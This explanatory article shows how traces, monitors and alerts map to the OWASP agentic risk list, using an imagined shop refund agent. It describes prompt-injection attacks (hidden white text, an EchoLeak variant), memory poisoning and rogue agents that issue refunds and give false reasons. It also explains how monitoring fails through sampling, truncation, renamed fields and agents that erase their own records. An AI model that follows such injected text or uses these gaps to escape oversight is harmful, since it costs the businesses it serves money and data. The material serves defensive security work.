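# Using traces, monitors and alerts to meet security risk lists for AI agents

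## Agents, security risk lists and telemetry

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It plans a step, acts, reads the result and acts again. Companies now give agents access to email, customer records, source code and payments, and security groups have begun to publish lists of the risks. Organisations most often cite the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published in December 2025.

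Organisations that run agents tend to respond to such a list by recording what their agents do, attaching monitors to the records, and presenting the result as proof that they have dealt with the risks. How much this proves depends on what the records contain, how well the monitors detect misbehaviour, and whether anyone can step in before the harm is complete. It also depends on what the organisation means by "compliance", which can refer to very different promises.

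### The agent loop

The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes an agentic system as a language model together with external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. For example, a shop might use such a system as a support agent that reads customer emails, looks up orders and issues refunds.

A customer emails a shop to say that a kettle arrived broken. The shop's software passes the email to the model, along with standing instructions and a description of the available tools. The model can only produce text, so it outputs a tool call, which is a request to run a function outside the model. This first call is to look up the order. The software runs the lookup and adds the result (one kettle, £35, delivered Tuesday) to the model's input. On the second pass, the model outputs a tool call to refund £35, and on the third, it outputs one to email an apology. The fourth output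 contains no tool call, so the run ends.

Suppose another customer emails a similar complaint that includes a few lines of white text on a white background. The hidden text is a fake notice from head office telling support staff to refund every order on the account without asking for the goods back. This is prompt injection, in which text in an agent's input makes the agent follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker can enter the text directly or place it in content the agent reads. The attack works because the model receives the shop's instructions and the customer's email as one body of text and cannot reliably distinguish commands from content it should only read.

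Because the agent has a refund tool, it can lose the shop money, whereas an agent that could only draft replies would at worst write a bad one. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* describes this as the difference between bad output and bad outcomes, and adds that an agent can be "working as designed" while it takes steps that a person would be unlikely to approve. The shop's payment service receives well-formed requests from an account authorized to make them, without anyone having stolen a password or broken into the service. Infosecurity Magazine's *Turning the OWASP Agentic Top 10 into Operational AI Security*, an opinion piece, argues that many of the most damaging cases similarly involve an agent doing something it was technically allowed to do.

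According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), "excessive agency", the gap between what a system should do and what its permissions let it do, often begins when developers grant broad access for convenience during prototyping and never withdraw it.

Attacks of this kind have already affected real products. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes a variant of EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The attacker emails an organisation and hides an instruction in the thread. When an employee later asks Copilot to summarise the thread, it instead uses the employee's permissions to compile earlier messages and attachments and send them outside the organisation, without the employee clicking on anything.

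### Traces, monitors and alerts

To find out what the refund agent did, the shop needs telemetry, the data a running system emits about itself. Telemetry comes as traces, metrics and logs.

A trace is the linked record of one agent run, from the request to the last action. It consists of spans, which are timed steps such as model calls or tool calls. Each span has named attributes, like the tool's name, the order number and the amount. The kettle run produces four model-call spans and three tool-call spans, all under a parent span that covers the whole run. An investigator can work back from a suspicious refund to the email that led to it, if the shop chose to record the email's text.

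A metric is a number that the system tracks over time, such as refunds per hour. A log is a timestamped entry about a single event, such as the payment service's record that it accepted a refund. The shop has to add instrumentation, the code or software that makes the agent emit telemetry. Many teams write their instrumentation to follow OpenTelemetry, an open standard with naming rules for model and agent steps.

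The server monitoring that shops have used for decades would miss the white-text attack entirely, because the agent responds quickly, reports no errors and writes a polite reply. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) notes that compromised agents in general can stay available and keep producing plausible routine output, and that the signs of trouble are odd sequences of tool calls or suspicious messages to other agents. Microsoft attributes the problem to the input, since an AI system acts on a context assembled from instructions, conversation history, tool results and retrieved documents, whereas a traditional service accepts inputs in a fixed format. A record of the request alone therefore leaves out much of what shaped the response.

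An evaluator is a rule, a classifier or another model that scores or labels a span, a trace or a whole session. The shop might write a rule that compares each refund with the price of the order, and use a second model to check whether the refunds in a trace fit the customer's complaint. A monitor continuously tests telemetry or evaluator scores against a condition, such as "more than three refunds to one customer in an hour", and alerts a person or another system when the condition is met.

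Each of these parts can fail on its own. The evaluator may give the malicious run a clean score. If the evaluator does catch the run, the monitor's threshold may be too high to trigger an alert. Even an alert that fires correctly at 2 a.m. may go unread until 9.

All of these are detective controls, which report an unwanted action after it has begun or ended. A preventive control stops the action before it takes effect. If the refund service refuses any sum above the order's price, or holds a customer's second refund until a manager approves it, the white text achieves little even when the model follows it completely. The same check can serve in either role. An evaluator that scores refunds overnight is a detective control, but it becomes preventive if the software waits for the score before issuing a refund and refuses the refund when the score is bad.

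Product descriptions can easily blur the line between prevention and detection. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that opens a sensitive document. Security staff detect the access, investigate, and restrict or disable the agent "before any impact occurs". But by then the agent has already read the document. Whether impact follows depends on how fast the staff are and what the agent does next, and an agent can make its next tool call within seconds. Sotiropoulos sorts his recommended mitigations under "Prevent" and "Detect", but even he lists rate limits and the signing of messages between agents under "Detect", though both can stop an action.

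Detective controls can still catch what preventive controls miss. The shop's refund limit blocks only the abuses that the shop foresaw, and without telemetry nobody would learn that attackers had found a way around it. According to *Agent-Native Applications*, security and governance define what the system should prevent and permit, and observability supplies the evidence on whether those boundaries still hold.

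### The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is an online community that publishes free security guidance under a nonprofit foundation. Its earlier Top 10 lists, which began with web applications, became a common baseline for security programmes. OWASP (2025) published its Top 10 for agentic applications on December 9, 2025, with "2026" in the title, and credits more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners. The launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario), names John Sotiropoulos as chair and Keren Katz as co-lead. According to OWASP's press release (2025), the review board included people from the US standards institute NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute.

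Reviewers also came from Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cisco and the agent-security firm Zenity, and OWASP (2026) lists other security vendors among the project's sponsors. The project therefore drew on people who see attacks first-hand, but some of the companies that helped write or fund the guidance also sell products marketed as meeting it.

The ten categories are coded ASI01 to ASI10, after OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative. The middle column below condenses OWASP's definitions. Resilient Cyber's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* quotes most of these definitions, and its author sat on the review board. The last column applies each category to the imaginary shop.

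| Category | The risk | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker redirects the agent's objectives, tasks or decisions. | White text turns "answer this complaint" into "refund every order". |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent stays within its permissions but uses a legitimate tool in an unsafe way. | The agent refunds orders for goods that arrived in perfect condition. |
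| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | An attacker exploits delegated trust or inherited credentials to gain access. | The agent still holds a manager's login and opens another customer's account for the attacker. |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A third-party agent, tool or related component is malicious or compromised. | An update to a parcel-tracking plug-in slips instructions into its results. |
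| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | An attacker turns code generation or tool access into a way to run code. | An attachment leads the agent to write and run a script on the shop's server. |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | An attacker plants false information that biases the agent's later decisions. | A false note, "this customer need not return goods", affects refunds weeks later. |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Weak checks let an attacker intercept, forge or alter messages between agents. | An impostor poses as the warehouse agent and confirms a return that never arrived. |
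| ASI08 Cascading Failures | A single fault spreads across agents and grows into system-wide harm. | One wrong product-recall notice sets off refunds, stock write-offs and supplier claims. |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | An attacker or a poor design exploits people's trust in the agent. | A manager approves a large refund because the agent claims to have checked the receipt. |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | A malicious or compromised agent departs from its function or scope and acts harmfully or deceptively. | The agent issues refunds that nobody requested and enters false reasons for them. |

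Early material uses a few other names. The December press release still calls the first category "Agent Behavior Hijacking", for example.

The agentic list extends OWASP's older Top 10 for LLM Applications, which covers applications built on large language models in general. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* notes that each agentic entry cross-references the older list. OWASP (2026) published a new edition of the older list on August 3, 2026, with mappings to the agentic list. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that excessive agency now ranks third in the older list, behind prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information.

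A single incident often falls under several of the ten categories. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) sorts documented failures of AI agents by OWASP category. Its 451 records within the list's scope carry 964 category labels, a little over two each, and 350 of the records (78%) carry more than one. In the white-text attack, for example, the email hijacks the agent's goal (ASI01), and the hijacked agent then misuses its refund tool (ASI02). A monitor for either category might catch the incident, so a table that assigns one monitor to each category can hide how much the categories depend on one another. The registry also warns against treating its labels as a severity score or an estimate of real-world risk.

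Some of the ten categories matter more than others, depending on the agent. For a single agent built in-house, like the shop's, Sotiropoulos focuses on seven and leaves out ASI04, ASI07 and ASI08, the risks that grow with outside components and networks of agents. The public evidence for the categories is also uneven. In their launch post, Sotiropoulos and colleagues give a named incident for six of the ten, but none for ASI03, ASI07, ASI08 or ASI09.

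HUMAN Security, which sells controls for agent traffic, reports in *The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025) that the document sets out two general principles before the ten risks. It defines one of them, "least agency", as giving an agent no more autonomy than the business problem justifies. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes it in almost the same way, as the minimum autonomy an agent needs for safe, bounded tasks. Least agency goes further than the older rule of least privilege, which limits what an account can reach. The shop applies least privilege by confining the agent to the orders of the customer who wrote in, and least agency by also letting it refund £35 alone but requiring it to ask a manager about £350.

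The second principle, "strong observability", means that an organisation can see what its agents do, why they do it, and which tools and identities are involved. HUMAN Security argues that each principle fails without the other. With least agency alone, an organisation restricts its agents but can't see where they still cause harm, and with observability alone, it can only watch them overreach in real time. By this argument, a programme of only traces and alerts is not enough, because it leaves out least agency.

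### Three meanings of compliance

A company that calls its agent "compliant" may mean that it has followed a voluntary list, passed a private audit, or met a legal duty. With a voluntary list, the company judges itself. In a private audit, an outside examiner tests the company against a standard that the company has chosen or a customer demands. A legal duty applies whether or not the company agrees with it, and a regulator or court can decide that the company has failed to meet it.

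OWASP's list is voluntary. OWASP describes it as practical guidance and a starting point for reducing risk, and it comes with no certification. OWASP's separate Agentic Adoption Challenge offers participants "recognition, certification", but its certificate would be a private credential and would not fulfil a duty under the EU's AI Act or any other law.

Agents, security risk lists and telemetry are usually connected through a control mapping, a table that shows which safeguard addresses each risk category or legal duty. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* builds one for the 2025 edition of the LLM list, with columns for the vulnerability, the control and the relevant legal provision. Its controls for excessive agency are least privilege, approval of individual actions, a policy check on each tool call, budgets and an action log. Only the log is clearly telemetry. The work also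 reports that its draft table cited the wrong article of the AI Act for transparency, an error that monitoring would not have caught.

The middle column is hard to fill in. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) credits both OWASP lists with turning scattered research into accessible, testable categories, but finds that they give little detail on what attacks look like and are hard to translate into controls. Cisco is promoting a competing framework, but the refund agent example supports its criticism. The entry "Tool Misuse and Exploitation" (ASI02) doesn't specify how many refunds in an hour are too many, or what a dishonest refund looks like in a trace. Each shop has to decide both for itself, so two shops could use quite different criteria and still both enter "monitored" beside ASI02.

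## What an agent trace records and what it leaves out

A shop's monitors can only test what the trace contains, whatever the shop lists beside ASI02. For example, a rule that compares each refund with the order price needs the refund amount. Instrumentation that follows OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions for agents omits that amount unless someone at the shop chooses to record it.

### Operations and attributes

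OpenTelemetry calls these naming rules semantic conventions. They give each kind of step a standard operation name and set of attributes, so that a monitoring product can recognise a tool call whichever agent framework (a library for building agents) produced it. Four operations cover most of what the refund agent does. An `invoke_agent` span records one run of the agent, a `chat` span records one call to the model, a `retrieval` span records one search of a document store such as the shop's returns policy, and an `execute_tool` span records one tool call. The table below summarises OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* and *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, as they stood in April 2026.

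| Operation | Main attributes that need no opt-in | Attributes that need an opt-in |
|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent` | Agent name, id and version; conversation id; requested model | Standing instructions; messages in and out; tool definitions |
| `chat` | Provider; requested and responding model; conversation id; amount of text in and out; reason the model stopped | Standing instructions; messages in and out; tool definitions |
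| `retrieval` | Identifier of the document store | Search text; documents found |
| `execute_tool` | Tool name, type and description; call id | Arguments; result |

The middle column describes a trace that records much of a run's structure but almost none of its content. Such a trace would show that the agent called the `issue_refund` tool at 14:02:07 and that the call took 300 milliseconds. The order number and the refund amount are arguments of the call, so they belong in the right-hand column, as does the payment service's reply.

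Some of the middle column also depends on the application. The agent's version appears only if the developers supply one. The conversation id groups the runs from one email thread, which helps an investigator when a customer writes three times and each message starts a new run with its own trace. But under OpenTelemetry's conventions, instrumentation should fill in the id only when it is readily available, so an application that manages its own message history may have to add it. The provider's name is a best guess, because many services imitate OpenAI's programming interface. Instrumentation may record "openai" for a model that another company hosts, and an investigator then has to work out the real host from the model names and the server address.

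The gap is larger for tool calls. Tools often run inside the application's own code, where automatic instrumentation may not reach them, so OpenTelemetry encourages developers to instrument those calls by hand. A shop is likely to write its own refund function, and if the developer forgets to instrument it, the trace shows two model calls with a 300-millisecond pause between them and no record of the refund.

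### One trace across several processes

The refund agent's tools may run in a separate program. Many agents reach tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol for connecting agents to servers that offer tools and data. If the shop's payments team runs such a server, a single refund involves two programs, possibly on two machines, and each program emits its own spans.

A shared trace id links the agent's spans to the server's. When the agent's software sends a request, it attaches a string called a `traceparent`, which has four parts: a version number, a trace id of 32 hexadecimal digits, the id of the span that made the request, and a flag showing whether the sender is recording the trace. The server reads the string and starts its own span with the same trace id, naming the sender's span as the parent. Web services usually pass the string in an HTTP header. The Model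 Context Protocol (MCP) project's final document on the subject puts it in the message itself, in a field called `_meta`. OpenObserve, which sells an observability platform, points out that the method therefore works whether the server runs locally or across a network. According to the description of StudioMeyer's *mcp-otel*, a small software package, the protocol's release candidate of July 2026 requires the connecting software to pass these fields through unchanged and deprecates MCP's own logging in favour of OpenTelemetry.

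OpenTelemetry's *MCP* page lists attributes for MCP traffic, including a session id, the address of any resource the agent reads, and the method, such as `tools/call` for a tool call. Another method notifies the agent that a server's list of tools has changed. These notifications are worth keeping for supply-chain risks (ASI04), because a plug-in that suddenly gains a new tool is worth checking.

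The link fails if the server ignores the string. The documentation of Strands Agents, an agent framework, describes instrumentation that adds the trace context to outgoing tool calls, but its server side works only for MCP servers in the same process as the agent. The instrumentation also relies on private parts of version 1 of the MCP library, though version 2 passes the context on natively. If a server doesn't take part, the shop still has its own span for the call. That span shows that the agent called the parcel-tracking service and how long the reply took, but not what the service did with the customer's address. OpenObserve calls MCP servers "black boxes" for this reason. A compromised third party could also report false spans about itself, so for outside servers the shop should give more weight to the client's record.

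### The trace of an injected refund

Suppose the customer who sent the white text has three past orders: a kettle (£35), a toaster (£48) and a coffee machine (£260). The visible part of the email complains only about the kettle, and the hidden part is the fake notice from head office. The shop's software looks up the returns policy before it calls the model, and the payments team runs the refund tool on an MCP server. Full instrumentation would produce these spans:

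```
SPAN                              CONTENT (only with opt-in)

invoke_agent refund-agent
├─ retrieval returns-policy       finds: "refunds need a return"
├─ chat support-model             reads: email, with white text
│                                 requests: list_orders
├─ execute_tool list_orders       returns: three orders
├─ chat support-model             requests: issue_refund, 3 times
├─ execute_tool issue_refund      kettle, £35
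│  └─ tools/call issue_refund     on the payment server
├─ execute_tool issue_refund      toaster, £48
│  └─ tools/call issue_refund     on the payment server
├─ execute_tool issue_refund      coffee machine, £260
│  └─ tools/call issue_refund     on the payment server
├─ chat support-model             requests: send_email
├─ execute_tool send_email        "We have refunded your orders"
└─ chat support-model             requests: nothing; run ends
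```

With the default settings, the shop's trace contains only what is in the left-hand column, plus timings and attributes such as the model's name. An honest customer whose three parcels all went missing would produce the same fourteen spans in the same order. A monitor could raise an alert at three refunds, but it would do so for the honest customer too. Whoever received the alert could not use the trace to tell the two cases apart, and would have to look up the email and the payments in other systems.

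When content recording is switched on, the first `chat` span contains the email. The model receives the text without the colours that hid the notice from human readers, so an investigator can read the notice in the span as easily as the complaint. The second `chat` span shows the model responding to one complaint with three refunds. The `retrieval` span may show that the policy the model had just received contradicted this, but OpenTelemetry specifies only an identifier and a relevance score for each document found, so the policy text may be missing. If the shop has edited the policy since, the identifier may lead to the wrong version.

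Even the full trace doesn't prove what caused the extra refunds. It shows that the white text reached the model before the refunds, which is strong circumstantial evidence, but the model might have misread the policy and refunded everything anyway. Wang (2026) points out in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the spans don't expose a model's private reasoning. The shop can test whether the hidden lines were the cause by removing them and running the same input several times, since the output varies, to see whether the extra refunds disappear. This test requires the exact messages, the tool results and the name of the model that responded. Honeycomb, another vendor, promises "full visibility into agent sessions" from these conventions in *Instrumenting AI Agents*, but an investigator could get that only from a trace with the right-hand column filled in, and only for the steps that someone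 has instrumented.

### The status of the conventions

OpenTelemetry's pages of April 2026 label both documents "Development", which means they may still change. Every attribute specific to models and agents has the same label, and only a few general-purpose attributes, such as the error type and the server address, are labelled "Stable". OpenTelemetry has since moved the conventions to a separate repository and, according to its *Moved* page, no longer maintains the old copy. Wang, who writes for the gateway vendor TrueFoundry, dates the move to June 2026 and reports that the new repository was still labelled "Development" and had no official release as of August 21. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, found no public timeline for a stable version in May, though it considers the core concepts settled and building on them "a reasonable bet".

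In the trade article *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions*, Shah (2026) reports that the project "stabilized" the conventions in June 2026, but he may have mistaken the move for a stable release. Sentry's *Gen_ai Attributes* lists 39 attributes as "stable", but that label belongs to Sentry's own scheme.

The practical danger for a security team is that a monitor can stop working without raising an error. Shah's summary mentions an attribute called `gen_ai.system`, whereas the April text identifies the provider with `gen_ai.provider.name`. If the team wrote a rule against the old name and then upgraded its instrumentation, the rule would match nothing, and the dashboard would show zero alerts as if all were well. To ease such changes, OpenTelemetry says existing instrumentation should keep emitting the older version of the conventions until the operator chooses the newer one through a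 setting. But a team that uses two libraries may then have agents emitting both versions, and a rule written for one will miss the other. Sending a known test case through each agent after every upgrade is a simple way to check that the alert still fires.

Products advertised as supporting the conventions can also differ in what they emit. Some use the standard names with the wrong type of data, and some convert the attributes into a private format before storing them. The team has to look at a few raw spans to find out whether a product does either.

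### Three places to instrument

The spans described so far come from instrumentation inside the agent's own code. The shop could also collect telemetry at a gateway, a server that relays the agent's requests to models and tools, or from the operating system of the machine that runs the agent.

Instrumentation in the code is the best at capturing what events mean. It can link a particular refund call to the model output that led to it, and it can add details that only the application holds, such as the customer's account number. Coverage depends on the framework. OpenTelemetry's 2025 post *AI Agent Observability* notes that some frameworks have built-in instrumentation while others rely on outside tools. According to OpenTelemetry (2026), supporting each new framework involves finding places in its code to attach to, matching its operations to the conventions, testing the result and keeping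 it working as the framework changes. A weakness that matters more for security than for debugging is that the instrumentation runs in the same process as the agent's software, so an attacker who can run code in that process can switch it off or feed it false spans.

A gateway runs outside that process. It records every request that passes through it, including the tool's arguments and reply if the shop chooses to keep them, even when a developer has forgotten to instrument the tool. Wang's employer sells one that exports its traces and metrics in OpenTelemetry's format. One gateway can also cover many agents written in different frameworks. But it doesn't record what happens inside the agent's process, such as a call to a tool that is an ordinary function in the shop's code, or a note the agent writes to a local file. It also doesn't record requests that bypass it. If the payment server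 accepts direct connections, an agent can use one without appearing in the gateway's log, so the shop has to close that route before it can treat the log as complete.

The operating system handles every file the agent's process opens, every program it starts and every network connection it makes. On Linux, an operator can use eBPF to run small monitoring programs inside the kernel. OpenTelemetry released version 1.0 of its eBPF instrumentation on October 30, 2026, and says it works on running applications without changes to their source code.

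This level can show what a script did, as in the ASI05 case from the table of risks, where an attachment leads the agent to write and run one. The code's trace may contain only a single `execute_tool` span named `run_script`, and the gateway records nothing if the script makes its own connections. The operating system's record would show the script reading a file of customer addresses and connecting to an unfamiliar server. For the white-text refunds, it would show only that the agent's process connected to the payment server, as it does all day. Encryption usually hides the contents of such a connection unless the instrumentation reads the data before the program encrypts it. The method also needs access to the machine, which the shop lacks if it rents a finished agent from a software company.

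These records are most useful together. A trace id can join the gateway's entries to the agent's spans, while the operating system's events may need matching by process and time. Disagreements between the records are worth investigating. If the payment service's ledger contains four refunds in an hour and the traces contain three, either the instrumentation missed one or something issued a refund outside the agent's normal path. Missing records also need attention, because an empty dashboard can mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting, according to a November 2026 post on OpenTelemetry's blog. The shop can tell which by comparing the number of runs its email system started with the number of traces that arrived.

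### Fields that security work needs

The attributes in these conventions suit engineers looking for slow, failed or expensive calls. Someone investigating misuse usually needs to know first whose authority the agent was using. The April text has attributes for the agent's name, id and version, but none for the person it acts for. The conversation id identifies a thread of messages, and several people may write in one thread. If the refund agent still holds a manager's login and uses it to open another customer's account (ASI03), the trace shows only a lookup by the refund agent. To find the misuse, an investigator also needs to know which customer wrote in and whose login the tool used. The shop can add both as its own attributes, but a vendor's ready-made monitor won't be set up to read them.

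Traces have no standard place for approvals either. If an agent has to ask a manager before it refunds £350, the trace may show only a four-minute pause and then the refund, unless the developers record the decision themselves. If they built the approval request as a tool, an `execute_tool` span records when it ran, and the manager's answer is in the result, which is recorded only if they opt in. The closest equivalent in MCP is `elicitation/create`, a method that servers use to ask the user for further information. A record of that call would show that a server asked someone a question. For trust exploitation (ASI09), the investigator also needs the name of the person who agreed and the text they saw on screen, because the agent may have claimed to have checked a receipt that it never opened.

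The April text has no operation for writes to memory. Wang reports that the new repository defines memory operations, but it had no release when he wrote, so a shop has to check whether its own instrumentation emits them. A trace also covers only one run. If an attacker plants the false note "this customer need not return goods" (ASI06), the planting and the bad refund may be in different traces, from conversations weeks apart. To connect them, the shop has to store the trace id of the run that wrote the note alongside it, and record that id again each time an agent reads the note. Otherwise the second trace shows that the agent followed the note but not where the note came from.

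The conventions also capture little about which components were running. Developers type the version attribute themselves, such as "1.0.0" or a date, and it stays the same if someone alters the software. Security teams prefer a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, which changes whenever the contents do. The April tables contain no field for a hash of the agent's instructions, tools or plug-ins. The tool definitions that the model received would reveal a tampered description, but recording them is opt-in, and OpenTelemetry recommends against doing so by default because they can be large. A hash of the definitions is only a few dozen characters, so the shop could put one on every `invoke_agent` span and keep a single full copy of each version elsewhere. After an incident with the parcel-tracking plug-in (ASI04), the shop could list every run that used the bad update.

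### What sampling loses

Busy services produce more traces than their owners want to pay to store, so many keep a random sample and discard the rest. This works well for performance problems. If a fault slows down one request in twenty, a 10% sample of a million requests still contains about 5,000 slow ones. But an attack may happen only once, and a 10% sample would probably miss it.

If the shop keeps each trace independently with probability *p*, it loses all *n* traces of an attack with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 10%, it loses the only trace of a single-run attack 90% of the time, and all the traces of a ten-run attack about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The chance of losing every trace falls below 5% once an attack reaches 29 runs.

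Sampling weakens monitors that count events more than these figures suggest, because those monitors need several traces to be kept. One example is the monitor that alerts on more than three refunds to one customer in an hour. If an attacker obtains ten refunds in that hour through ten separate emails, the monitor fires on the fourth refund when the data is complete. On a 10% sample, it fires only if at least four of the ten traces are kept, which happens about 1.3% of the time. The sample contains one of the ten refunds on average, and a single refund looks like ordinary business.

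The shop can keep its refund count exact by counting refunds before sampling discards most of the traces. OpenObserve describes a component that turns spans into per-tool metrics, which the shop could place ahead of the sampling step. The monitor would then fire, but the investigator might still find that the traces needed to explain the alert are gone.

The shop has to choose which traces to keep by what they contain, but software often decides at the start of a run, before the agent has acted. It passes the decision along in the flag at the end of the `traceparent`, so that all the services keep or drop the same traces. OpenTelemetry lists the attributes that instrumentation should supply early enough for this decision, including the operation, the provider and the model, but none of these indicates that the agent will issue three refunds half a minute later. The shop can instead hold all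 the spans until the run ends and then decide, which takes more memory but allows a rule such as "keep every run that moved money". The white-text run was neither slow nor failed, so a rule that keeps only slow or failed runs, a common choice for performance work, would discard its trace.

The simplest policy for a shop that handles a few thousand emails a day is probably to keep every trace that contains a consequential action and sample the rest. A company with millions of runs a day will find this harder to afford, and much of the cost comes from the text in the traces.

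### Capturing content and protecting the trace store

OpenTelemetry leaves instructions, user messages and model outputs out of traces by default because it considers them sensitive and often large. It also cites storage costs, regulation and the need to keep access to user data separate from access to operational data. Many evaluators need the omitted text. For example, a second model can't check whether the refunds in a trace fit the customer's complaint if the trace leaves out the complaint. OpenObserve says engineers need this text for debugging too, since they can usually fix a slow database query without reading the rows but usually have to read the prompt and the output to explain a bad model response.

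OpenTelemetry describes three ways to handle content. By default, the shop records none. It can instead record the content on the spans themselves, which suits testing, or any setting where the volume is manageable and the store complies with the applicable privacy rules. Or it can save the content in a separate store and put a reference to it on the span, which OpenTelemetry recommends for live systems that handle sensitive data or large volumes. With separate storage, an engineer looking into a slow run can read the spans without opening any customer's email, and the shop can limit access to the text to a small group of investigators. The April page still lists a common format for the references as future work, so one vendor's evaluator may not be able to follow references written by another vendor's tool.

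Recording content on the spans creates many copies of it. Each `chat` span holds the whole message history that the model received on that pass, so the white-text run stores the customer's email four times and the order list three times. If the customer later asks the shop to delete their data, the shop has to find every copy, including any it has exported to a vendor. Even with content recording switched off, the spans may still hold personal data. Sentry's list marks the agent's name and the conversation id as possibly personal.

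The text may also contain secrets. If a developer pasted the payment service's password into the agent's standing instructions, content capture copies it into every trace, and anyone who can read traces can issue refunds without using the agent. The same problem arises when a tool returns an access token or a configuration file. The trace store ends up holding extracts from every system the agent can reach, often under looser access rules than those systems have. An intruder who couldn't get into the order database might find much of it in the traces.

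Redaction (removing sensitive text before storage) reduces the damage. The best time to redact is before the text leaves the agent's process. OpenTelemetry supports this with a hook, a function that the shop supplies and the instrumentation calls with the messages. The hook can alter the messages, and the instrumentation should record the altered version. The instrumentation should also call the hook even when sampling drops the trace, so a shop could sample the spans but save the text of every run that moved money. The shop would then have to save the trace id with the text, since sampling may have dropped the span that carried the reference. Redacting later, in a program that collects telemetry from many services, is easier to manage centrally, but by then the card number has already crossed the network.

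A simple pattern can find card numbers because they have a fixed format, but it can't find a sentence in which a customer says she needs the kettle replaced before her chemotherapy starts. A filter strict enough to catch that sentence would also remove much of what the evaluator has to read. Redaction can also destroy evidence. If injected text contains an instruction to send order histories to a particular email address, that address is the investigator's best lead, and a filter that blanks out all addresses deletes it. The shop can instead replace each address with a code that is always the same for that address. An investigator can then see that one unknown address appears in forty runs, and someone with the right permission can look it up.

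Attackers can exploit a length limit too. OpenTelemetry notes that message content may exceed a monitoring product's size limit for a single attribute, and instrumentation may have an option to truncate messages. If the shop keeps only the first 2,000 characters of each message, an attacker can write 2,000 characters of harmless complaint and put the injected notice after them. The notice then reaches the model but not the evaluator. If the shop has to truncate messages, it should at least record their original length and fetch the full text of any unusually long message.

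Wang recommends that a company write its policy before it turns on content capture, covering which environments may capture full text, what the software filters out, where the telemetry may go, how long the company keeps it and who can retrieve it. The shop's policy should also cover the agent's own permissions. The agent's software needs to add records to the trace store but not to read or delete them. If its account could do all three, a hijacked agent could read other customers' emails or erase the records of its own actions. The evaluator does need to read the text, so its account is one of the most sensitive in the system. If an outside vendor runs the evaluator, the customers' emails go to that vendor.

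## Monitors for risks within a single agent run

Once the shop's traces contain the emails, order numbers and refund amounts, the shop has to decide which patterns should raise an alert. OWASP's categories are too broad to test directly, because no span has a field that records whether a goal was hijacked. The shop has to identify specific events in each category that would harm it, then write a condition on the telemetry for each event. A single run often contains enough evidence to check these conditions for goal hijack (ASI01), tool misuse (ASI02), identity and privilege abuse (ASI03) and unexpected code execution (ASI05).

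### From a risk category to a condition

According to OWASP's *Input threats*, a security team can define criteria for each risk it monitors to identify suspicious patterns, anomalies or intent. A refund agent that pays a customer more than the customer spent is an easy first example of "tool misuse", and building a working monitor for it takes six steps.

1. **Name the unwanted event.** The agent refunds more than the customer paid for an order. "Tool misuse" is too vague here, since two people could read the same trace and disagree about whether it had happened.
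2. **Find the observable sign.** The refunds on one order add up to more than its price.
3. **List the fields.** The monitor needs the order number and amount from the arguments of `issue_refund`, the price from the result of `list_orders`, and any earlier refunds from the payment ledger.
4. **Write the condition.** Earlier refunds plus this refund exceed the price.
5. **Set the severity.** This depends on how much harm the event does and whether the shop can undo it. Money that has left the account is hard to recover, so the shop might choose "high".
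6. **Record what the monitor cannot see.** It misses a full-price refund for a kettle that works perfectly, and any refund from a function that nobody instrumented.

A team that starts with the event finds out early that arguments and results are opt-in fields and that it has to switch them on. If it starts at step 3 instead, with whatever fields the instrumentation already emits, it may file alerts for slow or expensive tool calls under ASI02, though none of them would catch a dishonest refund.

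OWASP's logging suggestions cover much of step 3. They include timestamps, a trace or session identifier, a link to the actor, request rates, and the name and arguments of each tool call. Where privacy is a concern, OWASP allows hashed or summarised arguments. Hashed arguments would not work for this monitor, because software can check whether two hashed amounts are equal but not which is larger.

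The control mapping should include the result of step 6. For ASI02, an entry that lists refunds above the order price as monitored and refunds for undamaged goods as not monitored gives a reader much more to judge than the word "monitored" alone.

### The Arize guide

Arize sells monitoring for AI systems. Its January 2026 guide, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications: Compliance Guide*, by Natalia Skaczkowska-Drabczyk, pairs each of the ten categories with features of the company's product. The guide gives advice on tracing for all ten categories, suggests evaluators for nine and includes an entry for monitors for eight. For some categories, it also lists dashboards, test datasets, or a store for prompts with version control and approvals. The table below summarizes the evaluators and monitors.

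| Category | Examples of evaluators | What the monitors should watch |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Prompt injection; off-topic responses | "Sensitive metrics", unnamed |
| ASI02 | Choice of tool; choice of arguments | "Critical metrics", unnamed |
| ASI03 | None | None |
| ASI04 | Component behaviour; signatures | Unauthorized components; unexpected version changes |
| ASI05 | Dangerous code patterns | Code run outside a sandbox; suspicious execution |
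| ASI06 | Malicious memory entries; contradictions | Unusual memory writes; use of low-trust entries |
| ASI07 | Jailbreaks between agents; message format | Malicious messages; unusual routing |
| ASI08 | Loops; linked errors | None |
| ASI09 | Manipulative language; quality of advice | High-risk actions that bypass human review |
| ASI10 | Collusion; unusual use of resources | Unauthorized growth in scope; kill-switch triggers |

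The sandbox in the ASI05 row is an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. For ASI03, the guide recommends only tracing, which means recording the user, the session, and the credentials that one agent passes to another. A team that follows this advice will have useful records of who did what, but no monitor to check them.

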